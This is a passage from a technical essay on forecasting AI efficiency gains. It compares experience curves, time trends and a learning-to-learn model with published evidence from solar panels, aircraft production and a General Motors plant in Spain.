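Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas on technologies ranging from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data each. The formulas were the experience curve, the time trend, an experience curve with a one-year lag, a formula based on yearly output alone, and two that each combined two of these variables. At each date they fitted every formula to the earlier data, forecast the later costs, and recorded the error in logarithms.

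The experience curve gave the best forecasts, with the time trend close behind. The formula based on yearly output was worse at short horizons, which suggests that accumulated experience has some predictive value beyond that of current scale. But it was not much worse, so economies of scale may account for a good part of what looks like learning. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

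The formula combining time and cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. The formula combining yearly and cumulative production did worse at long horizons, which they attributed to its extra parameter. Adding a learning-to-learn term to a short AI series carries the same risk, because the extra term will improve the fit even if it makes the forecast worse.

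Nagy and colleagues also found that errors grew faster than linearly the further ahead the forecast, with the square root of the logarithmic error rising by about 2.5% a year. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The upper end hardly falls between 2020 and 2030, even though the central forecast falls by two-thirds.

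Lafond and colleagues asked whether forecasters could know in advance how large their errors would be. They took every run of six years in their 51 series, fitted the curve to the five yearly changes, and forecast up to 20 years ahead. They also simulated many datasets that obeyed an experience curve, to see what errors to expect if the model were true. The real errors were compatible with the simulated ones once the researchers allowed for a mild carry-over of noise from one year to the next.

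That gives forecasters a usable rule. If experience grows steadily, the variance of the forecast is about

1.37 × σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

where m is the number of yearly changes in the data and 1.37 is the allowance for carry-over. For solar panels, σ is 0.145 and m is 40. If past trends continue, the formula puts the price ten years ahead at 30% of its starting level, with a 95% range of 9% to 97%. So even with 41 years of data, the forecast can barely rule out no progress at all. A typical AI series has far fewer years.

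In these tests the experience curve was only slightly more accurate than the time trend, and the two usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. The comparison favored the experience curve, because Lafond and colleagues gave it the true figures for later production. Someone forecasting AI efficiency also has to predict investment, which adds another source of error.

The time-trend version of this method comes from *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015), which used data on 53 technologies. After adjusting for each technology's volatility, the paper found that errors at different horizons followed a common distribution. This makes it reasonable to borrow error bands from other technologies when AI data are scarce. However, the sample included only technologies with a significant rate of improvement, and many of the series came from published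 studies of experience curves. Technologies that stalled early are probably missing, so the true risk of a stall is likely higher than these tests suggest.

Forecasts of this kind can also be too cautious. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a comparison of expert judgements, time trends and experience curves for six energy technologies. All of the methods tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall. Six technologies from one sector are weak evidence of a general bias, but they show that assuming a constant rate is not always optimistic.

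### Why the learning rate might be constant

A good record of past fits is more convincing if a theory explains the pattern. Muth (1986), in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, proposed one based on random search among a fixed set of possible methods.

Suppose engineers want a cheaper way to do one step of a process. Each attempt has a random cost between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and they keep the new method only if it beats the best one so far. If the best cost so far is c, an attempt succeeds with probability c, and a success cuts the cost by half on average. The average reduction per attempt is therefore

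c × c/2 = c²/2

One attempt in ten succeeds when the cost is 0.1, and one in a hundred when it is 0.01. Improvements stay the same size in percentage terms but become rarer, and each halving of the cost takes as many new attempts as have already been made. The exact average cost after t attempts is 1/(t + 1). After the first few attempts, this is an experience curve in the number of attempts, with an exponent of 1, or a learning rate of 50%.

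Most real learning rates are lower than that. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) explained why in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, using a model of designs whose parts affect one another. Engineers pick a part at random. Changing it also changes the costs of the parts that depend on it, so they draw new costs for the whole cluster of d parts and accept the change only if the cluster's total cost falls.

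The chance that d random costs add up to less than some small total C is proportional to C^d. With clusters of three parts, halving the cost makes a success eight times rarer, so cost falls with the cube root of the number of attempts. Each doubling of attempts then cuts cost by 1 − 2^(−1/3), or about 21%, which is very close to the aircraft makers' 80% curve. In general,

b = 1/(γd)

where γ measures how rare cheap versions of a single part are. If γ is 1, clusters of two parts give a learning rate of 29% and clusters of ten give 7%. The total number of parts does not affect the exponent.

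When some parts are harder to improve than others, the slowest one eventually makes up most of the cost. If there is one bottleneck, cost stays flat for long periods and then drops sharply when someone improves that part. McNerney and colleagues saw this staircase pattern in their simulations, although the long-run exponent never changed. A sudden large gain in AI efficiency could likewise occur in a process with a constant learning rate.

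Their full formula for cost also has a slow start:

c(t) = c(0) × (1 + t/t₀)^(−b)

While the number of attempts t is small compared with the constant t₀, cost hardly falls. The slope on log-log axes then steepens until it reaches b. Muth's theory also allows for slow early improvement and an eventual end to cost reduction. So the measured exponent can rise for some time even though the engineers search at random throughout.

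AI training methods probably interact in the way this model requires, since Gundlach and colleagues found that design changes delivered less in combination than their separate gains implied. The assumption of blind search is less convincing because, as McNerney and colleagues accept, an intelligent designer would use knowledge of past attempts and do better than chance. The exponent would also change if engineers simplified the connections between parts. A constant learning rate is therefore a reasonable starting point only while the search method and the design's complexity stay roughly the same.

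### Plateaus, forgetting and uncounted experience

Three common departures from the constant-rate curve can mislead a forecaster who is looking for acceleration.

Some costs may not respond to learning, in which case total cost levels off at a floor. Adding a fixed floor f to the curve gives c = f + aX^(−b). If the first unit costs 100, of which 20 is fixed and the remaining 80 follows a curve with b = 0.322, the exponent measured on total cost falls from 0.26 at the first unit to 0.15 at the hundredth and 0.06 at the ten-thousandth. In *An Analysis of Learning Curve Theory & Diminishing Rates of Learning*, a US Air Force thesis, Hogan points to evidence that learning rates fall in some cases as output grows, so that constant-rate curves underestimate the cost of later units. A forecaster who extends the early slope of an AI series could likewise overestimate later efficiency.

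The slope can also steepen. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of space launch costs, used a statistical test for a break in the trend and found signs that learning sped up from about 2010.

Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* covers all 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. For the first 112 airplanes, labour per airplane looks like a textbook experience curve with a learning rate of 30%, falling to about a sixth of what the first one took. After that, labour per airplane rose.

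The usual suspects did not explain the rise. Benkard tested for the effects of a strike in 1977, economies of scale and the cost of changing the rate of production, and none of them accounted for much of it. What did fit was a model in which experience wears off:

experience this month = δ × experience last month + airplanes built last month

Adding the single parameter δ cut the unexplained squared error from 12.9 to 2.9. Benkard estimated δ at about 0.96 a month, so only 61% of Lockheed's experience remained after a year. Lockheed's output had swung between 4 and 42 airplanes a year, and under its union contract each round of layoffs or hiring moved many workers into jobs they had to learn again. When the company introduced a shorter version of the airplane, only about 70% of the experience carried over.

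Including forgetting in the model raises the estimated learning rate to between 35% and 40%, because the company was learning quickly enough to replace what it lost. Benkard notes that smooth production can hide forgetting. The same data could then fit either a 20% learning rate with no forgetting or a 25% rate with 5% forgetting.

Forgetting can also produce a false acceleration. After a slump, a company that rehires and retrains may cut its costs quickly while its cumulative output rises by only a few percent, so the measured exponent jumps. AI research may lose less than an aircraft factory does, because published methods and code remain available when people leave. While yearly experience grows several-fold, older experience is also such a small share of the total that losing some of it hardly matters, though it would matter more if investment fell.

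**Uncounted experience.** A factory seldom starts from nothing. The Stanford-B curve allows for this by adding a stock of earlier experience, B, to the count:

c = a(X + B)^(−b)

Suppose a company has already built the equivalent of 100 similar airplanes before production of a new model begins, and it learns at a constant 20%, so b = 0.322. If an analyst counts only the new model, the slope on log-log axes at any point is

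local exponent = b × X/(X + B)

| New airplanes built | Local exponent | Apparent learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.16 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 20% |

The company appears to learn faster and faster, although its true learning rate never changes, so undercounting the starting stock can look like learning to learn. McNerney and colleagues' formula for random search has the same form, with t₀ in place of B. The opposite mistake makes progress appear to slow. If a company started from zero but the analyst credits it with 100 earlier airplanes, the measured exponent starts far too high and falls towards 0.322.

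Lafond and colleagues estimate the missing stock by assuming that output had always grown at its later average rate. If first-year output is Q and output grows by a proportion g a year, the earlier stock is Q/g. The correction can be large when growth is slow. Milk is an extreme case. It improved by only about 2% a year, but its estimated experience grew by less than 1% a year, so its learning exponent is 2.6, equivalent to a learning rate of 83%.

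For AI, the size of the error depends on how experience is measured. Training computation that grows fivefold a year implies an earlier stock of only a quarter of the first year's total. Leaving it out gives 80% of the true exponent after one year and 96% after two. Research staff across the sector grow by 23% a year, which implies an earlier stock worth 4.3 years of first-year effort. Leaving that out gives 19% of the true exponent after one year, 64% after five and 87% after ten. Any series that counts research effort from 2012, when AlexNet appeared, could therefore show a decade of false acceleration. A simple safeguard is to refit the curve with several plausible values of B and check whether the exponent still rises.

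### Where AI forecasts assume a constant rate

Some forecasts of AI efficiency hold the annual growth rate constant, others the learning rate, and others the response to research spending.

Ho and colleagues fix the growth rate by building an exponential trend into their equation. They compared about 90 versions of the equation, including some in which the benefit of scale changed over time. These alternatives performed about as well as the one they chose, so their data do not clearly favour a constant growth rate. To compare the versions, they removed one model at a time and predicted it from all the rest, including later ones. This tests how well an equation fills gaps in the record but, unlike hindcasting, does not test how well it forecasts.

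Their trend, extended from 2014 to 2023, implies that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold. They urge caution about this figure because no comparison in their dataset directly shows a gain of even 10,000-fold, and because some methods help only at certain scales.

*The Race to Efficiency* (Lu, 2025) also assumes a fixed number of efficiency doublings a year, but counts hardware and algorithmic gains together. The results depend heavily on that number. In one example, reaching a target loss takes about 20 years if efficiency doubles every two years, but about six if it doubles twice a year. A forecast this sensitive to the growth rate needs a range of rates, preferably including some that change over time.

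Investors often fix the learning rate instead. In a panel discussion published by the Milken Institute (2026), one speaker described a model based on Wright's law in which the combined cost of AI hardware and software falls by 54% with each doubling of experience. This implies an exponent of 1.12, well above the range of 0.07 to 0.7 that covers most technologies in the survey cited by Way and colleagues. The speaker used a nonstandard measure of experience, data per unit of computing power, so other forecasters cannot safely combine the 54% with their own projections of computation or staff.

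The same speaker said that training costs were down 75%. If that is a yearly figure, costs are falling fourfold a year, and a 54% learning rate would require experience to grow about 3.4-fold a year. If experience growth then slowed to twofold a year, costs would fall only 2.2-fold a year on the same curve.

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation could affect the economy, makes software efficiency S depend on research spending I. Before any limit applies, the growth rate of efficiency is

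θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

where θ, φ and λ are constants. A positive φ means that good ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises. A negative φ means that earlier progress makes further progress easier, so the equation can produce acceleration if the user chooses that value.

With a positive φ, the equation is closely related to the experience curve. If λ is 1, solving it gives

S ∝ (R + B)^(1/φ)

where R is cumulative research spending since the start of the simulation and B is a constant that depends on the starting level of efficiency. This is the Stanford-B curve in terms of efficiency, with a learning exponent of 1/φ. Sahal's equivalence applies here too. If research spending grows exponentially, efficiency settles into a constant growth rate, and a user who looks only at the output could mistake it for a fixed time trend.

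*GATE* then multiplies the growth rate by a factor that falls from 1 to 0 as efficiency approaches an assumed maximum. The factor depends on the logarithm of efficiency, so if the maximum is 10,000 times the starting level, growth falls to half its unrestricted rate once efficiency has risen 100-fold. With a positive φ and constant research spending, growth can therefore only slow. Epoch AI said when it released the model that it planned regular updates, so the equations and default values in the current version may differ.

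## Adding a learning-to-learn term to the curve

Unlike an ordinary experience curve, the learning-to-learn model of Sáenz-Royo and Salas-Fumás allows progress to speed up even under steady effort.

### The equation and its four cases

Sáenz-Royo, in *Aportaciones del profesor Salas-Fumás a la dinámica de la eficiencia productiva*, gives the equation as

dA/dt = (γ + λA/A*)(A* − A)

The left side is the gain in efficiency per unit of time. On the right, A* − A is the distance between current efficiency and the ceiling, so it measures what the organisation still has to learn. The first bracket is the speed of learning, meaning the share of that distance the organisation closes in each period. The speed has a constant part, γ, and a learning-to-learn part, λA/A*, which grows as efficiency approaches the ceiling. Neither γ nor λ can be negative. (This γ has nothing to do with the γ in McNerney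 and colleagues' search model.)

Suppose the ceiling is 10, current efficiency is 4, γ is 0.05 a year and λ is 0.4. The speed of learning is 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.21, and the remaining distance is 6, so efficiency is rising by 1.26 a year. The speed of learning here is different from the learning rate.

The values of γ, λ and A* give four cases. A₀ is efficiency at the start.

| Case | Values | Efficiency at time t | Gain per year |
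|---|---|---|---|
| Constant learning | γ > 0, λ = 0 | A* − (A* − A₀)e^(−γt) | falls from the start |
| Pure learning to learn | γ = 0, λ > 0 | A*/[1 + (A*/A₀ − 1)e^(−λt)] | can rise until A is half of A*, then falls |
| Mixed learning | γ > 0, λ > 0 | formula given below | can rise, then falls |
| No ceiling | γ = 0, λ > 0, A* infinite | A₀e^(λt) | rises without limit |

When λ is zero, the organisation closes the same share of the remaining distance to its ceiling every year. *Learning to learn and productivity growth* treats this as the ordinary learning curve, but it differs from Wright's curve, which has no ceiling and depends on accumulated output instead of time. Setting λ to zero therefore does not give Wright's experience curve, and finding that λ is above zero does not by itself show that a constant learning rate is wrong.

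Pure learning to learn produces a logistic, or S-shaped, curve. The speed depends on efficiency as a share of the ceiling, so a factory at 4 out of 10 learns as fast as one at 40 out of 100. A factory at zero would never start learning, because it would have nothing to build on. The constant term in the mixed model lets it start.

Without a ceiling, the equation reduces to dA/dt = λA, which is growth at a constant percentage rate. Many AI forecasts assume this time trend, which is an extreme case of learning to learn.

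### Larger gains, but slower doublings

To find out when progress speeds up, let x = A/A*, the share of the ceiling reached so far. The equation becomes

dx/dt = (γ + λx)(1 − x) = γ + (λ − γ)x − λx²

This is a parabola in x, with its top at

x = 1/2 − γ/(2λ)

Yearly gains rise only while x is below this threshold. If λ is no greater than γ, the threshold is zero or negative, and gains shrink from the start. The threshold never exceeds one half, so a process that starts above half its ceiling cannot speed up, whatever its λ.

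With the values used above, the threshold is 0.5 − 0.05/0.8 = 0.4375. The table follows a process with a ceiling of 10.

| Efficiency | Gain per year at that point | Gain as a percentage of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 81% |
| 2 | 1.04 | 52% |
| 4.4 | 1.27 | 29% |
| 7 | 0.99 | 14% |
| 9 | 0.41 | 5% |

The absolute gain rises by more than half before it falls, while the percentage gain falls throughout. Doubling from 1 to 2 takes 1.1 years, from 2 to 4 takes 1.7 years, and from 4 to 8 takes 3.7 years.

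This happens for any permitted values of γ and λ. Dividing dx/dt by x gives the proportional growth rate:

growth rate = γ/x + λ − γ − λx

As x rises, the first term shrinks and the last term subtracts more, so the growth rate falls throughout. The learning-to-learn term adds speed in proportion to efficiency, which by itself would keep percentage growth constant, but the approaching ceiling lowers that growth. Doublings would come faster only if the speed of learning rose more than in proportion to efficiency, as it does in *GATE* when the user chooses a negative φ.

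Sáenz-Royo describes the growth rate in the pure case as first rising and then falling, which is true of the absolute gain but not the percentage gain. The difference may be small for a car plant, but it determines the forecast for AI because forecasters state AI progress in multiples.

Suppose AI efficiency can still rise 100,000-fold and is now growing threefold a year. Even if all of that growth comes from learning to learn, the equation implies that it stays close to threefold a year for most of the rise. Growth is still 2.7-fold a year when efficiency has risen 10,000-fold, then drops to 1.7-fold at 50,000-fold and almost stops soon afterwards. Applying the model to efficiency itself therefore gives an ordinary time trend that ends abruptly. If part of today's growth comes from γ, the slowdown begins immediately.

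### Applying the model to the logarithm of efficiency

The alternative is to measure progress on a logarithmic scale. Let

y = ln(A/A₀) / ln(A*/A₀)

so that y is the share of the logarithmic distance covered since the starting date. It is 0 at the start and 1 at the ceiling. The learning equation keeps its form:

dy/dt = (γ + λy)(1 − y)

The logarithmic growth rate of efficiency is dy/dt multiplied by ln(A*/A₀). Like the absolute gain before, this rate can now rise before it falls. If λ is greater than γ, the rate rises while y is below 1/2 − γ/(2λ), so each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, and then it falls.

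Ordinary and logarithmic scales give nearly the same halfway point when there is little room for improvement. If a factory can raise its efficiency from 1 to 1.5, the halfway points are 1.25 and 1.22. If efficiency can rise from 1 to 100,000, they are about 50,000 and 316. Data from a factory with so little room for improvement are therefore little help in deciding which scale to use for AI.

One reason to use logarithms is that improvements often come as percentages. Suppose researchers have 100 improvements left to find, and each raises efficiency by 12.2%, for a combined gain of about 100,000-fold. The number found so far is then proportional to the logarithm of efficiency. If each discovery makes the others easier to find, for instance by providing a better tool for testing ideas, the speed of learning should depend on the number found, and so on the logarithm of efficiency. This relationship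 is only approximate, because improvements can deliver less together than their separate gains imply, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

Another reason to add a learning-to-learn term is that a predicted speed-up in gains should not depend on whether the analyst records cost or efficiency. *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026) points out that a curve of constant learning becomes logistic when the analyst switches to the inverse quantity, such as from time per task to speed. For example, an invented factory might need 100 hours of labour per unit at first, never be able to need fewer than 10, and close half the remaining distance each year. Its labour per unit would fall by less each year, but its output per hour would rise by growing amounts before levelling off.

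| Year | Hours per unit | Units per 1,000 hours | Gain in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10.0 | – |
| 1 | 55 | 18.2 | 8.2 |
| 2 | 32.5 | 30.8 | 12.6 |
| 3 | 21.3 | 47.1 | 16.3 |
| 4 | 15.6 | 64.0 | 16.9 |
| 5 | 12.8 | 78.0 | 14.0 |
| 6 | 11.4 | 87.7 | 9.6 |

This is constant learning with no learning-to-learn effect when measured in hours, but when measured in output it is exactly the pure learning-to-learn curve, with gains that rise for four years and then fall. An S-shaped efficiency record is therefore weak evidence of learning to learn. Logarithms avoid the ambiguity because the logarithm of efficiency is the negative of the logarithm of cost. If efficiency growth rises on that scale, the proportional fall in cost speeds up by the same amount.

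Forecasters also tend to think of the limit itself in multiples. The slowing factor in *GATE*, for example, is 1 − y.

Evidence from whole economies points the other way. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, tested whether total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, tends to rise by a similar amount each year or by a similar percentage. They used US data from 1890 to 2022 and judged each description by its forecasts ten years ahead. They gave the constant-amount description a starting probability of only 10%, but by the end its probability was close to 100%. If US productivity was 1 in 1947, it rose by about 0.025 a year. That was 2.5% growth at first but only about 1.25% 40 years later, when productivity had doubled.

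The finding has limits. The yearly increase in productivity jumped in the 1930s, from about 0.02 to about 0.07 when productivity in 1890 is set to 1, and the test was inconclusive for China. Jones and colleagues also accept that they could not reject every model in which productivity curves upwards more gently than it would at a constant percentage growth rate. In the abstract of a July 2026 version, they make their strongest claim only for the United States and call the international data consistent with it. *Is growth linear not exponential*, a response to earlier work by Philippon, accepts the twentieth-century evidence but argues that growth over longer periods has clearly been faster than linear. Philippon's answer was to let the yearly increase jump at certain dates.

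The economy-wide result shows that percentages are not always the natural unit of progress, but it does not carry over to AI, where constant yearly amounts fit the record badly. If efficiency tripled in the first year and then rose by the same amount every year, it would be 9 times higher after four years, rather than the 81 times that yearly tripling would give, and growth in the fourth year would be only 1.29-fold. Ho and colleagues found no such slowdown between 2012 and 2023.

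The logarithmic version is the better choice for AI, but it assumes that the speed of learning rises with the logarithm of efficiency. A record of steady percentage growth shows only that efficiency multiplies.

### A worked example

Suppose efficiency can rise 100,000-fold from today's level and is growing threefold a year. The logarithmic distance to the ceiling is ln(100,000) = 11.51. y starts at zero, so the initial growth rate is γ × 11.51. This equals ln 3, or 1.099, when γ is 0.0954. For illustration, let λ be 0.3.

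The growth rate peaks when

y = 0.5 − 0.0954/0.6 = 0.341

At y = 0.341, dy/dt is (0.0954 + 0.3 × 0.341) × (1 − 0.341) = 0.130. Multiplying by 11.51 gives 1.50, and e^1.50 is about 4.5. Annual growth therefore rises from threefold to a peak of 4.5-fold after about 2.9 years.

| Years from start | Share of logarithmic distance covered | Efficiency relative to start | Growth rate at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
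| 0 | 0% | 1 | 3.0-fold a year |
| 1 | 10% | 3.3 | 3.7-fold |
| 2 | 23% | 13 | 4.3-fold |
| 2.9 | 34% | 51 | 4.5-fold |
| 4 | 48% | 260 | 4.2-fold |
| 5.8 | 68% | 2,600 | 3.0-fold |
| 8 | 85% | 17,000 | 1.9-fold |

The growth rate peaks when efficiency has risen only about 51-fold and could still rise nearly 2,000-fold. The rate then takes as long to fall back to threefold as it took to reach the peak. The speed of learning rises throughout, from 0.095 to almost 0.4 as researchers approach the ceiling, and growth slows only because they have less left to find.

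The result depends heavily on λ and the ceiling, and nobody knows either value well. Every row in the next table starts at threefold growth.

| Possible improvement | λ | Peak growth rate | Years to peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000-fold | 0.1 | 3.0-fold a year | 0.2 |
| 100,000-fold | 0.2 | 3.5-fold | 2.5 |
| 100,000-fold | 0.3 | 4.5-fold | 2.9 |
| 100,000-fold | 0.5 | 7.7-fold | 2.8 |
| 1,000-fold | 0.3 | 3.4-fold | 1.4 |
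| 10 million-fold | 0.3 | 6.2-fold | 4.0 |

When λ is only slightly above γ, the model accelerates too little to detect. For the same λ, a higher ceiling produces more acceleration, because threefold growth uses up a smaller share of the remaining distance and γ is lower.

Values of λ from different studies may not be comparable, because on the logarithmic scale they depend on the date at which y is zero. In the example, measuring y from the peak instead of from year 0 gives exactly the same future path, but with γ and λ both equal to about 0.198. Some of what looked like learning to learn becomes part of the constant, because the earlier learning happened before the new starting date. The question for a forecast is whether λ exceeds γ when both are measured from today.

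### The solution and Bass's diffusion equation

The mixed equation has an exact solution. Separating the variables and splitting the fraction into two parts gives

ln[(γ + λy)/(1 − y)] = (γ + λ)t + constant

When y starts at zero, the constant is ln γ, and solving for y gives

y(t) = [1 − e^(−(γ+λ)t)] / [1 + (λ/γ)e^(−(γ+λ)t)]

Efficiency is then A(t) = A₀(A*/A₀)^y(t). For the original version, in which x starts above zero, let K = (1 − x₀)/(γ + λx₀). The solution is

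A(t) = A* × [1 − γKe^(−(γ+λ)t)] / [1 + λKe^(−(γ+λ)t)]

Marketing researchers know the equation well. In *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), Frank Bass used it to describe how a new product spreads, and tested it on eleven consumer durables. Some people buy the product of their own accord, and others buy it because earlier buyers have influenced them. The textbook chapter *Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model* writes the equation as

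dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

where F is the share of eventual buyers who have already bought. Replacing F with y, p with γ and q with λ gives the mixed learning model. Discoveries that researchers would make anyway correspond to independent buyers, and discoveries that depend on earlier ones correspond to imitators.

The match lets forecasters borrow results that marketing researchers have already worked out. The time to the peak is

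ln(λ/γ)/(γ + λ)

The chapter shows that, for a given γ, the acceleration lasts longer as λ rises until λ is about 3.59 times γ, and then gets shorter. A stronger learning-to-learn effect makes the peak higher, but it also brings researchers to the ceiling sooner. The longest possible acceleration is therefore about 0.278/γ. In the worked example, growth can accelerate for at most 2.9 years, whatever the value of λ. Under this model, for growth to keep accelerating for ten years from a threefold start, γ could be no more than 0.028, which means efficiency would need room to rise more than 10^17-fold.

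Bass's estimation method also carries over. Because the equation is a parabola, an analyst can regress each period's gain on the level reached and its square, then calculate γ, λ and the ceiling from the three coefficients. For the logarithmic version, the gain is the yearly change in log efficiency, and the level is the total change in log efficiency since the start.

The ceiling is hard to estimate this way. The chapter fits the model to 35 quarters of iPhone sales and gets a ceiling of 2,084 million phones. If the coefficient on the squared term changes by one standard error in either direction and the other coefficients stay the same, the ceiling becomes about 1,500 million or 3,400 million. The same proportional error on a logarithmic scale would turn a 100,000-fold ceiling into one of about 4,300-fold or more than 100 million-fold. AI efficiency series are noisier than the iPhone series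 and usually have fewer observations.

The equation also runs on time, so it assumes that effort stays the same. Bass, Krishnan and Jain dealt with a similar problem in 1994 by multiplying the right-hand side by current marketing effort. For AI, the corresponding factor would be research effort:

dy/dt = (γ + λy)(1 − y) × effort

At the start of the worked example, raising effort by 37% would lift growth from threefold to 4.5-fold a year even with no learning-to-learn effect. A forecaster who leaves out the effort term will attribute the results of any investment boom to λ.

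### Where the term might come from

Sáenz-Royo and Salas-Fumás assume that an organisation learns faster the more it knows. Novikov starts from a more basic assumption, that a learner keeps meeting situations and knows how to handle only some of them. The level of learning, L, is the chance that the learner has already mastered the next situation.

Suppose there are K situations, all equally likely. In each trial, the next situation is new with probability 1 − L. The learner masters a new situation with probability g, and each one mastered adds 1/K to L. Without forgetting, the average gain per trial is

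ΔL = (1/K) × g × (1 − L)

If 20 of 100 situations are mastered and g is 0.5, the average gain is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.004. The shape of the curve depends on how g changes as the learner improves.

| Chance of mastering a new situation | Gain per trial | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | γ(1 − L) | exponential approach to the ceiling |
| Proportional to the level reached | μL(1 − L) | logistic |
| Proportional to a power of what remains, (1 − L)^a | η(1 − L)^(1+a) | power law |

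Here γ, μ and η are constants. The first row is constant learning and the second is pure learning to learn, with μ in place of λ. If the chance is a constant plus a part proportional to L, the result is the mixed model. The derivation also sets a limit that the original equation lacks. A chance cannot exceed 1, so the speed of learning cannot rise further once the learner masters every new situation at the first attempt.

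In the third row, new situations get harder to master as fewer remain. The unmastered share falls as (1 + aηt)^(−1/a), where t is the number of trials. If cost is proportional to this share, it follows an experience curve with a learning exponent of 1/a, after a slow start. An 80% curve needs a to be about 3.1. Muth's random search gives the same equation with a equal to 1, and McNerney and colleagues' model gives it with a equal to the number of connected parts when their own γ is 1. So the same process can produce a constant learning rate if experience makes the next discovery harder, or a learning-to-learn curve if experience makes it easier.

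A forecaster still has to decide how mastering a situation affects efficiency. If each mastered situation multiplies efficiency by the same factor, L corresponds to y and the logarithmic version follows. If each one adds the same amount of output per hour, gains follow the ordinary scale and doublings slow down.

The derivation assumes the rising chance in the second row and does not explain why mastery should get easier. In Novikov's model, the learner has either mastered a situation or not, and skill in one situation does not transfer to another. Novikov names this as a limitation and suggests that models of learning to learn with two or more levels could remove it. For AI research, the assumption would have to be supported by evidence that earlier discoveries make later ones easier, for example by providing better experimental tools or theories that rule out bad ideas in advance.

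The curve itself cannot supply that evidence. Novikov shows that three other mechanisms also produce power laws, and that their curves are indistinguishable in shape:

- Learners differ in speed. Each closes a constant share of the remaining distance, but the slow ones account for more and more of what is left, so the average follows a power law.
- A single learner's error has many components that shrink at different constant speeds, which has the same effect on the total.
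- Some situations are much rarer than others. If the k-th most common one occurs with a probability proportional to k^(−(1+β)), the unmastered share falls as a power of experience with exponent β/(1+β).

In the last case, the learner masters every situation the first time it sees it and never forgets, but still produces an 80% curve if β is about 0.47. Its progress slows only because rare situations take time to turn up. Novikov concludes that nobody can infer how a learner works from the shape of its learning curve. So a close fit to a constant learning rate does not prove that researchers are searching blindly, nor does an S-shaped efficiency record prove that they have learned to learn.

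## What factory data say about learning that speeds up

The main evidence for the mixed learning model comes from one car factory in Spain. *Learning to learn and productivity growth* reports that the factory's productivity growth first rose and then fell, as the model predicts. However, the published estimates are inconsistent with each other, and records from other workplaces mostly show learning that slows from the start.

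### The plant and its data

The plant belonged to a multinational carmaker and began regular assembly in 1984. Sáenz and Salas (2012), in *Cambio técnico en la industria del automóvil en España (1983-1992)*, describe what is almost certainly the same plant, General Motors' factory at Figueruelas, near Zaragoza. (They are the same two researchers, under shorter names.)

General Motors built its first cars there in 1982, with a single shift of workers who mostly had little or no experience making cars. It added a second shift in 1983. The monthly data run from September 1984, when output had begun to settle, to March 1992, before the company started preparing the plant for a new model. The basic car stayed the same throughout these 91 months, but the data leave out the first two years of production.

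The researchers measured total factor productivity. Cars per worker can rise just because a company buys more machines, and this measure corrects for that. Sáenz and Salas counted output in standard cars, labour in full-time workers and capital in fixed assets at constant prices. Their estimates give

productivity = cars / (capital^0.39 × labour^0.61)

Productivity grew by an average of 0.49% a month, or about 6% a year. They cite the same yearly rate for Toyota from 1950 to 1987, and 2% for General Motors as a whole.

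Monthly output also changes for reasons unrelated to learning. A strike in 1987, for example, cut output by 27% in April, 34% in May and 16% in June. To separate such disruptions from the trend, the researchers used an error-correction model, which estimates a long-run relationship and short-run departures from it together. In simplified form:

change in log output = −0.175 × last month's gap + effects of recent changes in output, capital and labour + effects of strikes, holidays and shift changes

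The gap is the difference between actual log output and the level the long-run relationship predicts. If output is 10% too low one month, the first term raises it by about 1.75% the next. Sáenz and Salas estimate that output takes five to six months to return to the long-run path.

In the learning study, the researchers compared three models of how productivity changes over time: constant percentage growth, a Bayesian learning model and the mixed learning model. Sáenz-Royo reports that the mixed model fitted best, after correcting for its extra parameters, and that γ and λ both differed from zero. None of the three models depends on the number of cars built so far, so the comparison did not include Wright's experience curve.

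### Checking the estimates

Over six to seven years, productivity rose from 1.046 toward a ceiling of 1.530, which is 46% higher. The share of the remaining gap to that ceiling closed each month rose from 2.75% to 3.71%. Sáenz-Royo puts the fastest growth at month 40.

We can work out γ and λ from these figures. The plant started at 1.046/1.530, or 68.4%, of its ceiling, so

γ + 0.684λ = 0.0275

γ + λ = 0.0371

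Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.316λ = 0.0096, so λ is about 0.030 and γ is about 0.007. With these values, the learning-to-learn part of the speed is initially three times the constant part, which matches what Sáenz-Royo reports.

Under the mixed equation, gains can rise only while productivity is below a threshold, which is 39% of the ceiling for these values. The plant was already at 68%, so its gains should have shrunk from the first month. On the fitted curve, productivity rises by 0.0133 in the first month and by only 0.0047 in month 40.

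The formula for when gains peak, ln(λ/γ)/(γ + λ), gives 40.5 months, but it assumes a process that starts from zero. Such a process would reach a productivity of only about 0.6 by month 40, far below the 1.046 at which this plant began. Extending the fitted curve backwards puts the fastest gains about 28 months before the first observation.

Changing the scale does not make the reported parameters reproduce the reported peak. If we measure progress from the plant's starting level, the initial speed is γ alone, so γ is 0.0275 and λ is 0.0096. If we use the logarithms of the two productivity levels, γ is about 0.026 and λ is about 0.011. In both versions λ is smaller than γ, so neither allows any acceleration.

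The plant's productivity could still have followed an S-shape that these parameters do not describe. Sáenz and Salas publish half-yearly averages of output, capital and labour, which allow a rough check. The table applies their exponents to the averages for the first half of each year, because output was usually lower in the second half.

| First half of | Productivity (1985 = 100) | Change from a year earlier |
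|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 100 | – |
| 1986 | 113 | +13% |
| 1987 | 100 | −11% |
| 1988 | 126 | +26% |
| 1989 | 133 | +6% |
| 1990 | 132 | −1% |
| 1991 | 135 | +2% |

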